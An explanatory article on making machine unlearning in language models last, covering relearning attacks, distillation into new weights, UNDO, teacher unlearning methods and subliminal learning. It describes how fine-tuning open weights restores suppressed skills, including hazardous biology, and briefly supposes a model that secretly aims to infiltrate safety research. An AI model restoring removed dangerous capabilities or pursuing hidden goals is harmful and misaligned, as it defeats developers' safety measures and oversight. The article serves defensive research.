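# Making unlearning last by distilling into new weights or resetting layers

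## What lasting forgetting means and how it is measured

Machine unlearning is the attempt to make a trained AI model lose something it has learned, such as one person's data, a copyrighted book or a dangerous skill, without training a new model from scratch. The usual approach for language models, the systems behind chatbots, changes what the model writes but leaves the underlying knowledge or skill in place, and a little more training brings it back. Some methods change the model much more. The developer damages or discards much of what training built, then rebuilds only the wanted part.

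### Why nobody can simply delete a skill

A language model is a formula whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights. A small research model may have 100 million of them. The model takes in text as tokens (words or fragments of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. These probabilities are its only output. A chatbot writes its reply by picking a token according to them, adding it to the text and repeating the process.

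Before training, a program fills the model's weights with small random numbers, a step called random initialization. At this point the model predicts nothing useful. The training program then takes real text, checks what probability the model gave to the token that came next, and shifts the weights slightly to raise that probability. Developers repeat this over billions or trillions of tokens. The model learns grammar, facts and arithmetic through these same small adjustments, and no one assigns them to particular places in the model.

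Unlike a database, a model has no separate entry for each document that a developer could look up and delete. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) makes this point, particularly to policymakers. Bruce Lee, who led much of the work on lasting removal in language models, goes further in his essay *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. He writes that weights useful for prediction end up supporting many behaviours at once, and that what people recognise as one capability is a consequence of that whole structure. This picture is informal and probably too strong for single facts. The discussion under *distillation robustifies unlearning*, a blog summary by Lee's team, includes the qualification that factual recall often sits in specific parts of a network, while a broad skill like deception likely does not.

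### The standard: a model that never learned it

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a 100-million-weight model on two billion tokens, half English and half Korean, then tried to remove its Korean. The model that learned both languages is the *reference model*. The *forget set* contains Korean documents, examples of what the model should lose, and the *retain set* contains English documents, examples of what it should keep. The *oracle model* has the same design but was trained only on the billion English tokens. Because it never learned Korean, it serves as the standard for real forgetting.

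Many researchers call retraining without the unwanted data the gold standard. Bogen and colleagues put the term in quotation marks because filtering removes only the training data that someone can identify, and a model may still infer the removed information from the remaining data.

For a commercial model, the standard is also usually impractical. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the computing power used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with training costs rising 3.5-fold a year. According to estimates charted in Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, the most expensive run cost under a million dollars a decade ago and costs hundreds of millions now. The developer must also filter the data by deciding whether each document belongs in the forget set. For something like knowledge useful in making weapons, that means sorting trillions of tokens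 of web text with very few mistakes.

### Suppression and the relearning attack

Developers therefore usually fine-tune the finished model, which means training it a little further on a small, chosen dataset. A common method lowers the model's performance on the forget set while keeping it steady on the retain set. Afterwards the model fails at Korean, but it may still have the underlying ability.

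*Suppression* is forgetting that shows in a model's outputs even though the capability can still be recovered from its weights. In *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) hypothesize that fine-tuning adds a kind of inhibitor, a shared mechanism that blocks certain responses in certain contexts. On this account, removing the inhibitor undoes the whole edit, so retraining on some of the forgotten material can restore the rest, including parts the attacker never had.

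Testers cannot tell from a model's outputs whether unlearning removed a capability or only suppressed it. The standard test is the *relearning attack*, in which a tester fine-tunes the unlearned model on forget-set material and measures how fast the capability returns. The attack is also a realistic threat, because anyone who downloads a model with public weights can do the same. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) defines it somewhat more broadly, allowing the attacker's data to come from the forget set, the retain set or a mixture. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) reports that none of the well-known unlearning methods tested could prevent relearning when enough learning rates (training step sizes) were tried.

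The outcome of an attack means little by itself. Any model can learn Korean if someone teaches it enough Korean, and the oracle is no exception. In the companion arithmetic test of Lee and colleagues, where multiplication and division were the skills to remove, even the oracle reached 50% performance under the full attack, according to the team's blog discussion. What matters is whether the unlearned model relearns faster than a model that never had the skill. Lee and colleagues turn this into a *robustness score*:

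robustness = (P_method − P_unlearned) / (P_oracle − P_unlearned)

Here P is performance on the forget task after the attack, for the method under test, plain unlearning and the oracle. In an invented example, a plainly unlearned model recovers to 80% accuracy, the oracle reaches 50%, and a new method's model reaches 59%. The score is (59 − 80) / (50 − 80) = 0.7, so the method has closed 70% of the gap between plain unlearning and the oracle. A score of 0 means the method is no better than plain unlearning, and a score of 1 means its model is as hard to reteach as the oracle.

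Under this formula, a model so badly damaged that it reaches only 20% after the attack scores 2, which makes it look twice as robust as the oracle. A robustness score is therefore meaningful only alongside a measurement of what the model can still do on the retain set. *Distance Is Not Enough* builds the same condition into its definition of robustness, which excludes models whose general usefulness has collapsed.

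### Removing a capability and deleting records

The word "unlearning" covers two aims. The older one, which differs from the aim in the Korean example, is to remove the influence of particular records from a model. This aim comes from privacy law. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets people demand that companies erase their personal data, and researchers asked whether companies could comply without completely retraining their models.

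That aim has an exact definition. Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues (2024), in *Are we making progress in unlearning?*, use a version borrowed from differential privacy, a mathematical theory of how much a computation reveals about any one record. Training involves chance (random initialization, the order of the data), so retraining without the records yields a whole spread of possible models. An unlearning procedure passes at level (ε, δ) if, for every set R of possible weights,

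Pr[unlearned model in R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[retrained model in R] + δ

and the same holds with the two models swapped. With ε and δ both zero the two spreads coincide, and the deletion is exact. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, no outcome may be more than about 10.5% likelier under one procedure than under the other.

None of this requires the model to fail on the deleted records. If a Korean blogger asks for her posts to be removed from the training data, a model retrained without them still reads Korean and may well predict her sentences about as well as before, because it learned the language from thousands of other writers. In *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) conclude that if the model never memorised the records, the correct way to delete their influence is to leave the model as it is. They propose calling the deletion of specific records'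 influence "untraining" and keeping "unlearning" for removing everything that a behaviour's examples represent. Capability removal is then measured against a model trained on no instances of the behaviour, including those outside the forget set.

The two aims coincide when the forget set contains every relevant example. Lee and colleagues designed their Korean test so that a clean oracle exists, but in practice no one can list every passage that contributes to a model's skill in biology. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues acknowledge that very general abilities may have no natural set of examples to leave out, and so no oracle even in principle.

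The position paper *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) would instead reserve the term for record deletion, judged against retraining, and call most capability work something else, such as suppression or alignment. (Here "suppression" means aiming to lower the probability of certain outputs, whereas elsewhere it usually means a failure, the recoverable forgetting described above.) The paper's strongest case is a model trained on mathematical reasoning data that its developer had no right to use. If the developer must delete that data, blocking the original questions is not enough. The model should also lose any general mathematical skill that came from the data, to the extent that a retrained model would lack it. Record deletion can therefore entail losing a capability, and a model that merely declines to answer achieves neither record deletion nor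 capability removal.

Yoon and colleagues argue that when a developer cannot retrain a leading model just for comparison, it should name the best available proxy, such as a retraining study at smaller scale. Most of the evidence on lasting removal in language models is of this kind and comes from a single 2025 study by Lee and colleagues. Its main tests use models of 100 and 300 million weights, small enough to train an oracle for each.

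The aims also need different tests. Privacy researchers often use a membership inference attack, which tries to determine whether a given record was in the training data. A model can pass this test for every record in the forget set and still have the dangerous skill those records illustrate. Meeting the retraining standard does not guarantee privacy either. *Machine Unlearning as Private Retroactive Algorithms* (2026) points out that someone who compares a model before and after a deletion may learn more about the deleted record than they could from the original model alone. Most work on lasting forgetting in language models pursues capability removal, so "unlearning" means that from here on unless privacy is mentioned.

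### Distillation and KL divergence

*Distillation* trains one model, the student, to match the next-token probabilities of another, the teacher. At each position, the teacher provides a probability for every token in the vocabulary, which is much more information than the single correct token provided by ordinary training on text. Companies already distil large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run.

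The student needs a number to reduce, and the usual choice is the *KL divergence*, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. At each position in the text it is

KL(teacher ‖ student) = Σ p · ln(p / q)

where p is the teacher's probability for a token, q is the student's, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. Take a vocabulary of three tokens and the opening words "The cat sat on the":

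| Next token | Teacher p | Student q | p · ln(p / q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| mat | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2355 |
| sofa | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.0811 |
| roof | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.0693 |
| Sum | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0851 |

The divergence is about 0.085 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. It is zero only when the two columns of probabilities match exactly. Swapping teacher and student gives about 0.092. Lee and colleagues use the order shown, known as forward KL, which penalises the student most for giving a low probability to something the teacher gives a high probability.

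Distillation matters for forgetting because the student learns from the teacher's probabilities, not its weights. If an unlearned teacher spreads its probability almost evenly over the vocabulary whenever Korean appears, the student learns to do the same. Lee's team compares this to an algebra teacher who pretends not to know algebra, and whose students therefore don't learn it. But a teacher model's probabilities can carry traces of the knowledge it suppresses, and then the comparison no longer holds.

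### Two ways to rebuild a model

One family of methods trains a student model to copy an unlearned teacher. In *Unlearn-and-Distill*, the developer suppresses the capability by ordinary fine-tuning and then distils the result into a student with randomly initialized weights. *UNDO*, short for Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs, instead starts the student from a damaged copy of the unlearned model. The *mixing coefficient* α sets the share of each weight that random noise replaces, from 0 to 1, and the *noise scale* β sets the size of that noise relative to a standard random initialization. With both at 1, the student starts from a fresh random initialization. Both methods come from Lee and colleagues.

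The other family of methods has no unlearned teacher. The developer damages the reference model directly, then trains it again on data worth keeping. The damage can come from adding noise or from *partial reinitialization*, which sets chosen layers or weights back to random values. Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues found this pattern in most submissions to a 2023 competition at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. These submissions had an "erase" phase and then a "repair" phase, which was commonly ordinary training on the retain set. The competition drew 1,121 teams, and its task was record deletion. A model had been trained to guess people's ages from photographs of their faces, and some of those people had asked for their data to be deleted.

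The families overlap somewhat, because a few competition teams also trained the repaired model towards the original model's predictions on retained examples. But unlike an unlearned teacher, the original model still has whatever the developer wants removed, so a team that copies it has to rely on the choice of examples to keep that out of the repaired model.

### The job in order

A developer who wants forgetting to last has roughly six things to do. Anyone working without a teacher skips the second.

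1. Decide whether removal is necessary. Suppression may be enough if outsiders can only send the model questions and the harm is moderate, as Lee allows in his essay. Public weights, or a determined attacker with the means to fine-tune, change the answer.
2. Prepare the teacher by unlearning the reference model, and check what its probabilities still give away.
3. Choose the starting weights: wholly random, partly noised, or original with some layers reset.
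4. Repair the model, by distillation or by training on retained data, until it performs acceptably on the retain set.
5. Add up the price in computing and in abilities that did not come back, preferably on a small trial before committing to a full run.
6. Attack the result by relearning, and compare it with an oracle or with the closest substitute the developer can afford to train.

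## Why fine-tuning the original weights is not enough

Rebuilding a model takes a lot of compute, so a developer should first ask whether better fine-tuning would be enough. Lee and colleagues tested whether ordinary unlearning fails only because it trains the model toward the wrong outputs. Raising a model's error on the forget set does not make it resemble an oracle, a model that never saw the data, so they fine-tuned the original model to copy an oracle directly. It still relearned the forgotten skill quickly.

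### The two test setups

The language setup is the Korean test already described, with its 100-million-weight model. The team scored each model by its loss on 500,000 unseen tokens of each language. (Loss here is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct next token, so lower is better.)

In the arithmetic setup, a larger model with 300 million weights should keep addition and subtraction but forget multiplication and division. The team generated a million problems, using numbers up to 50 for addition and subtraction and up to 20 for multiplication and division. Some are bare equations and others are short word problems about marbles or cookies. Training ran for 1,000 steps on a mix of one part problems to three parts ordinary English text. The oracle got extra English in place of the multiplication and division problems. Before any unlearning, the reference model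 solved about 87% of the problems of either kind.

Multiplication is harder to separate from addition than Korean is from English. Korean and English documents look very different, but multiplication and addition problems share digits, layout and much of their wording.

### Copying a model that never learned

The experiment compares three models:

| Model | Starting weights | Training | Speed of relearning |
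|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Random | Retain data, with no forget data | Slow |
| Matched reference model | Reference model, with both skills | Copies the oracle's outputs | Fast |
| Random student | Random | Copies the oracle's outputs | Slow, close to the oracle |

Lee and colleagues copied the oracle's behavior into the students by distillation, using KL divergence on the full original training mix. That mix includes the Korean text, so the students also learned to reproduce the oracle's poor guesses about Korean. In the language setup, distillation took one pass through the data at the original training's starting learning rate. This is far more training than ordinary unlearning, which took 100 steps for two of the three methods the team tried on Korean.

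The distillation loss approached zero for both students in both setups. The reference model they were trained to match no longer showed knowledge of Korean in its outputs.

The team then fine-tuned all three models on forget-set data for 500 steps. For Korean, this was about eight million tokens, less than 1% of the Korean that the reference model had originally seen. They repeated the attack at ten learning rates from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³ and tracked the best result an attacker could have reached by each step. In both setups, the matched reference model relearned much faster than the other two, and the order was the same at every learning rate. The random student relearned at close to the oracle's speed. Lee and colleagues plot these speeds as curves and don't give a single number for the gap.

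The random student and the matched reference model had the same design, teacher and training data, and differed only in their starting weights. Whatever made the reference model relearn faster must therefore have come from its earlier training. Copying the teacher changed the reference model's answers but did not remove the cause of its faster relearning.

### How identical outputs can hide different weights

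An invented model with two weights, a and b, shows how this can happen. Its output for an input x is a·b·x. In version A, a = 0 and b = 10. In version B, a = 0 and b = 0.1. Both versions output 0 for every input, so you can't tell them apart by their outputs.

We now train each version for one step on a single example, where x = 1 and the correct output is 1. With the error ½(ab − 1)² and a learning rate of 0.01, the step raises a by 0.01·b and leaves b unchanged. In version A, a becomes 0.1 and the output becomes 0.1 × 10 = 1, so one step restores the whole skill. In version B, a becomes 0.001 and the output becomes 0.0001, so the step restores almost none of it.

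Here b stands for the machinery behind a skill and a for the switch. Fine-tuning towards an output of 0 can stop once a reaches 0, because the error is then gone and nothing pushes b down. In his essay *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee similarly says that in real models the easiest path for the optimizer, the program that adjusts the weights, is to reconnect the suppressed behaviour to structure that is still intact. He adds that he has no formal argument for why this must be so.

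Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) prove in *Erased, but Not Gone* that an unlearned image classifier can give the same output as a retrained one on every example in the dataset while its internal representations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer) differ. The proof doesn't establish how common this mismatch is, so they also looked for it in trained networks. One unlearning method, SCRUB, matched retraining on accuracy, with 0% on the forgotten class and 99% on the rest. But on a similarity scale from 0 to 1, its representations of the forgotten class scored 0.52 against those of retrained models, compared with 0.80 for a separately retrained model and 0.58 for the original model with no unlearning. This result is weaker evidence than the oracle experiment because matching accuracy is a much looser condition than matching full probabilities, but it supports the same conclusion.

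Some researchers still expect to reach the oracle from the original weights. *Unlearning by Extrapolating a Shrink-and-Heal Lookahead* (2026) describes a method that estimates an oracle's outputs and distils the original model towards them. The paper proves that repeated rounds converge to the oracle, but the proof applies to a linearized model, an approximation that treats the effect of each weight on the output as fixed. In the two-weight model, the effect of a depends on b, and the approximation leaves out that dependence. The proof therefore does not contradict the experiment, which is the better guide to real networks.

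An unlearning recipe that uses less compute than retraining may also work for one training history and fail for another. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) considers two simple regression models trained on the same data in different orders. Gradient ascent, which raises the error on the forget set step by step, makes the two models diverge exponentially fast, so they can't both end up at the model that retraining would have produced.

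### Was the match close enough?

The matched reference model's loss approached zero but did not reach it. The model may have kept a slight bias towards correct Korean, too small to show in an average over all the text, and relearning may have amplified it. The random student only partly addresses this worry. Its loss also approached zero, but it had never known Korean, so its remaining errors had no reason to favour it. Measuring each student's loss on Korean text alone would help settle the matter.

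Whether unlearning appears to work also depends on which inputs the testers try. In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, Yang and Yeung (2026) taught invented facts to open language models of up to 1.7 billion weights, ran several unlearning methods on them, and compared the results with models retrained without those facts. Some of the unlearned models looked adequate when tested with the same phrasings as in training. On new paraphrases, their loss on the supposedly forgotten facts averaged 2.82 nats lower than that of a model that had never learned them, which means they gave those facts roughly seventeen times the probability. Methods that train on outputs had mostly suppressed the particular wordings they were trained on.

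Yang and Yeung's models were much further from their reference than the models in the oracle experiment were from theirs. They also tested a few invented facts, which leave more room for untested wordings than a billion tokens of varied Korean. Their result is a good reason to distrust a loose match, but it doesn't account for the fast relearning. They also found that retraining the same reference twice can shift the loss on a fact by about 0.9 nats, so a model can be identical to the oracle only up to the noise of training.

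If the models' outputs still differed slightly after matching, the result supports a slightly weaker theoretical claim, that models with nearly equal outputs can differ greatly in capability. The practical lesson barely changes, because a developer unlearning a real model has no oracle to copy and will usually end up with a worse match than this one.

### Do larger models behave the same way?

The models in the oracle experiment were small and weak. Before unlearning, the language model's loss on English text was 4.94 nats per token, which means it typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 0.7%. Korean made up half of its training data, whereas in a commercial model the dangerous material might be a tiny fraction of the data and closely tied to harmless science.

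For ordinary unlearning, though, fast recovery does occur in bigger models. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports relearning attacks on Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with 80 times as many weights as the Korean one. It measures recovery on WMDP (the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology and cybersecurity. After a modest amount of fine-tuning, a model unlearned with RMU, a method that scrambles the model's internal activations on forget-set text, regained 27 percentage points of accuracy. A variant regained 30. Some other models recovered little, mainly because unlearning had already badly damaged their general abilities. In *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026), fine-tuning Llama 2 on facts about fictitious authors also quickly undid unlearning by three standard methods. The paper's own method resisted relearning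 better, but not as well as retraining.

Fine-tuning methods can improve, and some withstand attacks better than others. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) finds that, among models that had forgotten to the same degree, those unlearned by changing the less prominent directions in their internal representations recovered less knowledge after an attack. *UNO* (2025), a study of image generators unrelated to UNDO, found more mixed results. After an attack, every unlearned model produced less of the forgotten class than a retrained oracle did on handwritten digits, but more on photographs of celebrities. Behaviour immediately after unlearning didn't predict which would happen.

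None of these results repeats the oracle matching on a large model. Starting afresh could also help less at scale, because a large oracle that never read about dangerous pathogens would still know much ordinary biology and might pick up the rest quickly. That would narrow the gap between suppression and removal. Lee expects that how much damage a model needs will depend on its size, the length of its training and the kind of capability. He also suspects that no method applied after training that uses little compute will ever be robust. His suspicion rests largely on small models, but results from larger ones give developers little reason to expect otherwise against a serious attacker.

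### When suppression is enough

Suppression may be enough when the weights stay on the developer's servers, outsiders can't fine-tune the model freely, and a leak would do limited harm. Users who can only send prompts can't run a relearning attack, but they can still try rewordings and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions). The developer should therefore test the suppressed model on phrasings not used in the unlearning.

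Many companies let customers fine-tune a hosted model on their own data. Suppression can still work in these cases if the company keeps control of the fine-tuning process. Screening uploads for forget-set material helps but does not fully protect the model, because in vision models, training on retained data alone can bring forgotten examples back. The company can also rerun its forget-set tests on each customer's version and refuse to serve any that has recovered the skill.

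Suppression isn't always adequate, even when the developer keeps the weights private. Someone may steal them. The developer may also want to argue that a model is safe because it couldn't do something even if it tried, and suppression can't support that argument. In Lee's example, a model secretly aims to infiltrate safety research, but it would do less damage if it didn't know where the relevant discussions happen.

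Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it permanently loses control over how they are fine-tuned. An attacker can try many learning rates and keep the best result, as Lee and colleagues did, and each of their Korean relearning setups needed only one high-end graphics processor. A developer who publishes weights and needs the capability to stay removed should plan to replace the original ones.

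Even when a skill has really been removed, an attacker can teach it to the model again, so removal helps most for broad skills that take a lot of data and computing to teach. Removing a short list of facts may do little against someone who already has the list, since that person hardly needs the model. It matters more if training on a few known facts would bring back others that the attacker doesn't have.

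## Preparing the unlearned teacher and finding what its outputs still reveal

A student copies its teacher's probabilities, including the mistakes, so a developer who plans to replace the original weights should first correct those probabilities. The teacher can be vulnerable to relearning attacks, because the developer will discard or damage its weights anyway. But it must perform well on the retain set, and its outputs should reveal as little as possible about the forget set.

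### Three ways to make a teacher

Lee and colleagues used three published methods to make teachers in both the Korean and arithmetic setups. Each method fine-tunes the model to minimize the sum of two losses, one that degrades the model's behaviour on the forget set and one that preserves it on the retain set.

*GradDiff*, short for Gradient Difference, minimises

L = −L_forget + L_retain

where both terms are the ordinary next-token loss. Because of the minus sign, training raises the loss on Korean while keeping it low on English. The formula gives no target for what the model should predict in place of the correct Korean token. It also has no floor, so training can push the Korean loss up indefinitely.

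*MaxEnt*, short for Maximizing Entropy, does set a target:

L = L_uniform + L_retain

L_uniform is the KL divergence between the model's probabilities on forget text and a uniform distribution, which gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability. If the model matches the uniform distribution, its outputs on that text reveal nothing about which token comes next.

*RMU*, short for Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, works inside the model:

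L = L_misdirect + L_preserve

In chosen layers (5 to 11 of the model's 14, in these experiments), the first term pushes activations on forget text toward a random direction, and the second keeps activations on retain text close to the original model's. The later layers then receive meaningless input whenever Korean appears, and the outputs degrade as a side effect. Developers usually put a weight on the second term, written β in *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026). Some methods, such as *DUET* (2026), get a teacher by prompting a model instead of fine-tuning it.

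These formulas lead to very different outputs on Korean. The Gemma tokenizer that Lee's team used has about 256,000 tokens, so a model that guesses uniformly has a loss of ln(256,000), or about 12.45 nats. At the setting the team chose, MaxEnt raised the reference model's Korean loss from 3.47 to 12.38, so the correct token typically got a probability of about 1 in 238,000, close to a uniform guess. English loss rose from 4.94 to 4.99, which lowered the typical probability of the correct English token by about 5%.

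GradDiff far overshot the uniform level, with Korean losses between 30 and 35 depending on the learning rate. At 35, the correct token has a probability below one in a thousand trillion. A forget loss this high is no sign of deeper forgetting. A model can reach it simply by putting all its probability on some unrelated token, or by identifying the right token and pushing it down. In the second case its outputs still reveal the answer, much as a pupil who gets every true-or-false question wrong must know the material. Forward KL limits how much a student can learn from the suppressed token, because it weights each token by the teacher's probability, so a token near zero contributes almost nothing.

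RMU did worst on this test. Its lowest learning rate raised Korean loss to only 7.27 and already raised English loss to 5.46. Higher rates caused more forgetting but ruined the model's English, with English loss reaching 9.85 at the highest rate.

### Choosing a setting from a sweep

The team tried eight learning rates for each method and kept the one with the best balance between retain and forget performance. Part of the arithmetic sweep shows why one or two tries would not have been enough:

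| Method | Learning rate | Addition and subtraction | Multiplication and division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | – | 87.5% | 86.75% |
| GradDiff | 7 × 10⁻⁶ | 90.75% | 83.25% |
| GradDiff | 8 × 10⁻⁶ | 81.5% | 1.5% |
| GradDiff | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 18.25% | 0% |
| MaxEnt | 6 × 10⁻⁵ | 86% | 12.75% |
| MaxEnt | 9 × 10⁻⁵ | 79.5% | 1.25% |
| MaxEnt | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.5% | 1.5% |
| RMU | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 75.75% | 22.75% |
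| RMU | 8 × 10⁻⁶ | 61.5% | 6.75% |
| RMU | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 44.25% | 2.5% |

GradDiff forgets almost nothing at one learning rate and nearly everything at the next, so a coarse sweep that jumped from 7 × 10⁻⁶ to 2 × 10⁻⁵ would have missed the usable setting. MaxEnt works over a wider range. Every rate the team tried from 7 × 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ left addition and subtraction at about 80% or better, with multiplication and division below 6%. This is a practical reason to prefer MaxEnt for large models, where a fine sweep is infeasible.

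Small differences in such a table mean little. All the accuracies are multiples of 0.25%, which is consistent with a test of 400 problems of each kind. With 400 problems, 1.25% and 1.75% differ by two correct answers, and chance alone can move a score near 80% by about four points either way. A sensible procedure is to drop every setting whose forget performance is clearly above chance, then choose the one with the best retain performance from the rest, treating near-ties as ties.

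Lee and colleagues settled on MaxEnt at 9 × 10⁻⁵ and RMU at 8 × 10⁻⁶, then distilled both teachers into randomly initialized students. The RMU student relearned multiplication and division faster than the MaxEnt student, though still much more slowly than the RMU teacher. The team's explanation is that a student's robustness depends on how well its teacher separates the skill to be forgotten from the one to be kept. The RMU teacher's results fit this explanation, since it still answered about one forbidden problem in fifteen correctly and probably gave the right answer a sizeable probability on others. But this is a single comparison, the two methods also work differently, and RMU might do better with more tuning or on a larger model.

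*Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) gives another reason to choose gentle settings. Across 50 unlearning runs, each followed by the same fine-tuning attack, forgetting that happened before retain-set performance worsened by more than 0.1% survived the attack, while forgetting beyond that point was usually reversible. If the same threshold applied to the Korean model, only one of the eight MaxEnt rates would meet it (2 × 10⁻⁵, with a Korean loss of 11.70). The chosen rate raised English loss by about 1.1%, which matters little for a randomly initialized student but more for one that starts from the teacher's weights.

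### How an ignorant-looking teacher can still teach

Lee's team ran into a failure outside its main experiments. Using TinyStories, a collection of short, simple stories made for training very small models, the team unlearned a small teacher's ability to tell stories involving trees, then distilled the teacher into a small student. The student was vulnerable to a relearning attack, which the team would not have expected of a model trained without the tree stories. In a related preliminary test, filtering the forget data out of the distillation text did not help, although the same filtering worked for Korean.

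The team's explanation is that Korean text is recognizable from its first character, so a teacher can behave differently on Korean than on other text. A story that is about to mention a tree, however, looks like any other story until it does, and the teacher's predictions along the way can reveal some of what it would have written.

Lee's team gives the example of a company with two data centers, one public and one secret. A developer who wants a model to forget the secret site's location deletes every sentence about that site from the distillation text. A harmless sentence about the public site remains, beginning "The company's data center is in". A teacher trained on text about both sites assigns probability to both locations as the next words.

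Say it gives the public site 0.5, the secret site 0.4 and everything else 0.1. A student that gives the public site 0.89, the secret site 0.01 and everything else 0.1 then has a KL divergence of

0.5 · ln(0.5 / 0.89) + 0.4 · ln(0.4 / 0.01) + 0.1 · ln(0.1 / 0.1) ≈ 1.19 nats

The whole penalty comes from the secret site. To reduce it, the student has to raise its probability for a place not named in the text.

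Unlearning the teacher first should lower that 0.4, but only in contexts close enough to the forget set. The teacher may keep its old probabilities after a differently worded opening, such as "The firm keeps its servers in". The developer also can't simply make the teacher uncertain after every such opening, because the same words begin sentences that it should still complete with the public site. A skill like dangerous biology may have a great many such openings, because it shares much of its vocabulary with ordinary biology.

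### Skills that travel through unrelated text

In the data center example, someone can see the leak by looking at the probabilities after the right words. A leak is harder to see in *subliminal learning*, where a teacher passes on a trait through unrelated text. Alex Cloud and colleagues, who first described the effect, prompted a teacher to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A student trained on those numbers began to name owls as its favourite animal.

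*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested a skill rather than a simple preference, such as a liking for owls, and used an invented skill that no model could have met before. The team built a tiny neural network with random weights and trained a large open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, to predict the four numbers the network would output for any four input numbers. This teacher model needed 50,000 examples to learn the task. It then wrote 250,000 lists of words and answered 10,000 everyday instructions, and the team removed every output that contained a digit or a word from the task's prompt.

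The student was a fresh copy of the same original model. It learned to match the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely tokens at each position of this harmless text. On new inputs, the student's predictions explained 38% of the variance in the correct numbers, compared with 92% for the teacher. A linear formula fitted to the task explains 27%, so the student had learned some of the function's nonlinear shape, but not much. The effects were weaker with two other random networks. A second student, trained on the same text without the teacher's probabilities, explained none of the variance.

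In *Beyond Owls*, the student trained on the teacher's probabilities picked up more of the hidden skill than the student trained on its text. This matters here because Unlearn-and-Distill and UNDO both train on the teacher's probabilities. However, an unlearned teacher's probabilities on harmless text may carry less of the skill, because it hides the skill even when asked, whereas the teacher in *Beyond Owls* would show it.

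### Must teacher and student start from the same weights?

The original explanation for subliminal learning depends on shared starting weights. In distillation, each training step moves the student's weights a small distance η against the gradient g_distill, which is the direction that would raise the distillation loss fastest. Let g_trait be the same kind of gradient for a loss that measures the trait. One distillation step changes the trait loss by approximately

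−η · ⟨g_trait, g_distill⟩

where the angle brackets are the inner product, which is positive when the two gradients lean the same way. If it is positive, the student moves toward the trait whatever the training text contains. Cloud and colleagues showed that, under suitable conditions, a student that starts at or near the teacher's initial weights moves in this way on its first step.

*Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) tests whether this continues over a whole training run. It uses a small network that classifies handwritten digits, with ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs that have no meaning. The teacher learned to classify the digits. The student started from the same initial weights as the teacher and learned only to match the teacher's three meaningless outputs on images of random noise.

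The student correctly identified 55% of real digits, averaged over 100 runs, where guessing would get 10%. The two gradients were nearly perpendicular (an average cosine of 0.0075), but on 78% of steps they pointed slightly in the same direction. When Kitkana and Arora removed this alignment from every step, accuracy fell to 10%. A published countermeasure, which holds the student near its original outputs early in training, reduced accuracy only to 49%.

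Until this autumn, most of the evidence suggested that the effect requires the teacher and student to share an origin. Cloud and colleagues found that the preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, argued that the student learns to add a single direction to its internal activations, and that this direction has different side effects in different models. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) concluded that the two models must share an initialization.

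Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, doubted that the effect was general. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by freezing the model and training a small add-on. In their tests, the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights, and it was fragile even with LoRA. One student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 13% without it, against a baseline of 9%.

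*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, October 2026) reported transfer between models that differed in initial weights, training data, data order, size and even architecture. Tang and colleagues also saw transfer when they trained all the weights without LoRA, contrary to Nief and colleagues. Most of their detailed tests used models with 160 million weights, close in size to the Korean model.

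The benefit of a shared origin depends on what the student trains on. When students trained on number sequences that the teacher had written, 97% of same-model runs beat every control run, and the student's preference typically rose by 35 percentage points in the winning runs. With different initial weights and data order, 19% of runs beat every control, and the typical gain was under one point. When students trained on the teacher's probabilities for text the students had written, same-model pairs had no consistent advantage, and a preference for bears passed to the student in 26 of 30 pairings of different models.

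Tang and colleagues also tried to locate the signal by removing 43 animal-name tokens from a version of the loss that used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens. Transfer between copies of the same model fell sharply but did not disappear. There was almost no transfer from a 160-million-weight teacher to a 410-million-weight student. Much of the transfer between unrelated models is therefore probably the same leak as in the data center example, in which the teacher gives forbidden words slightly too much probability in harmless contexts.

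Randomly initializing the student removes the extra channel for information that comes from sharing a starting point with the teacher, but it does not protect against information present in the teacher's probabilities.

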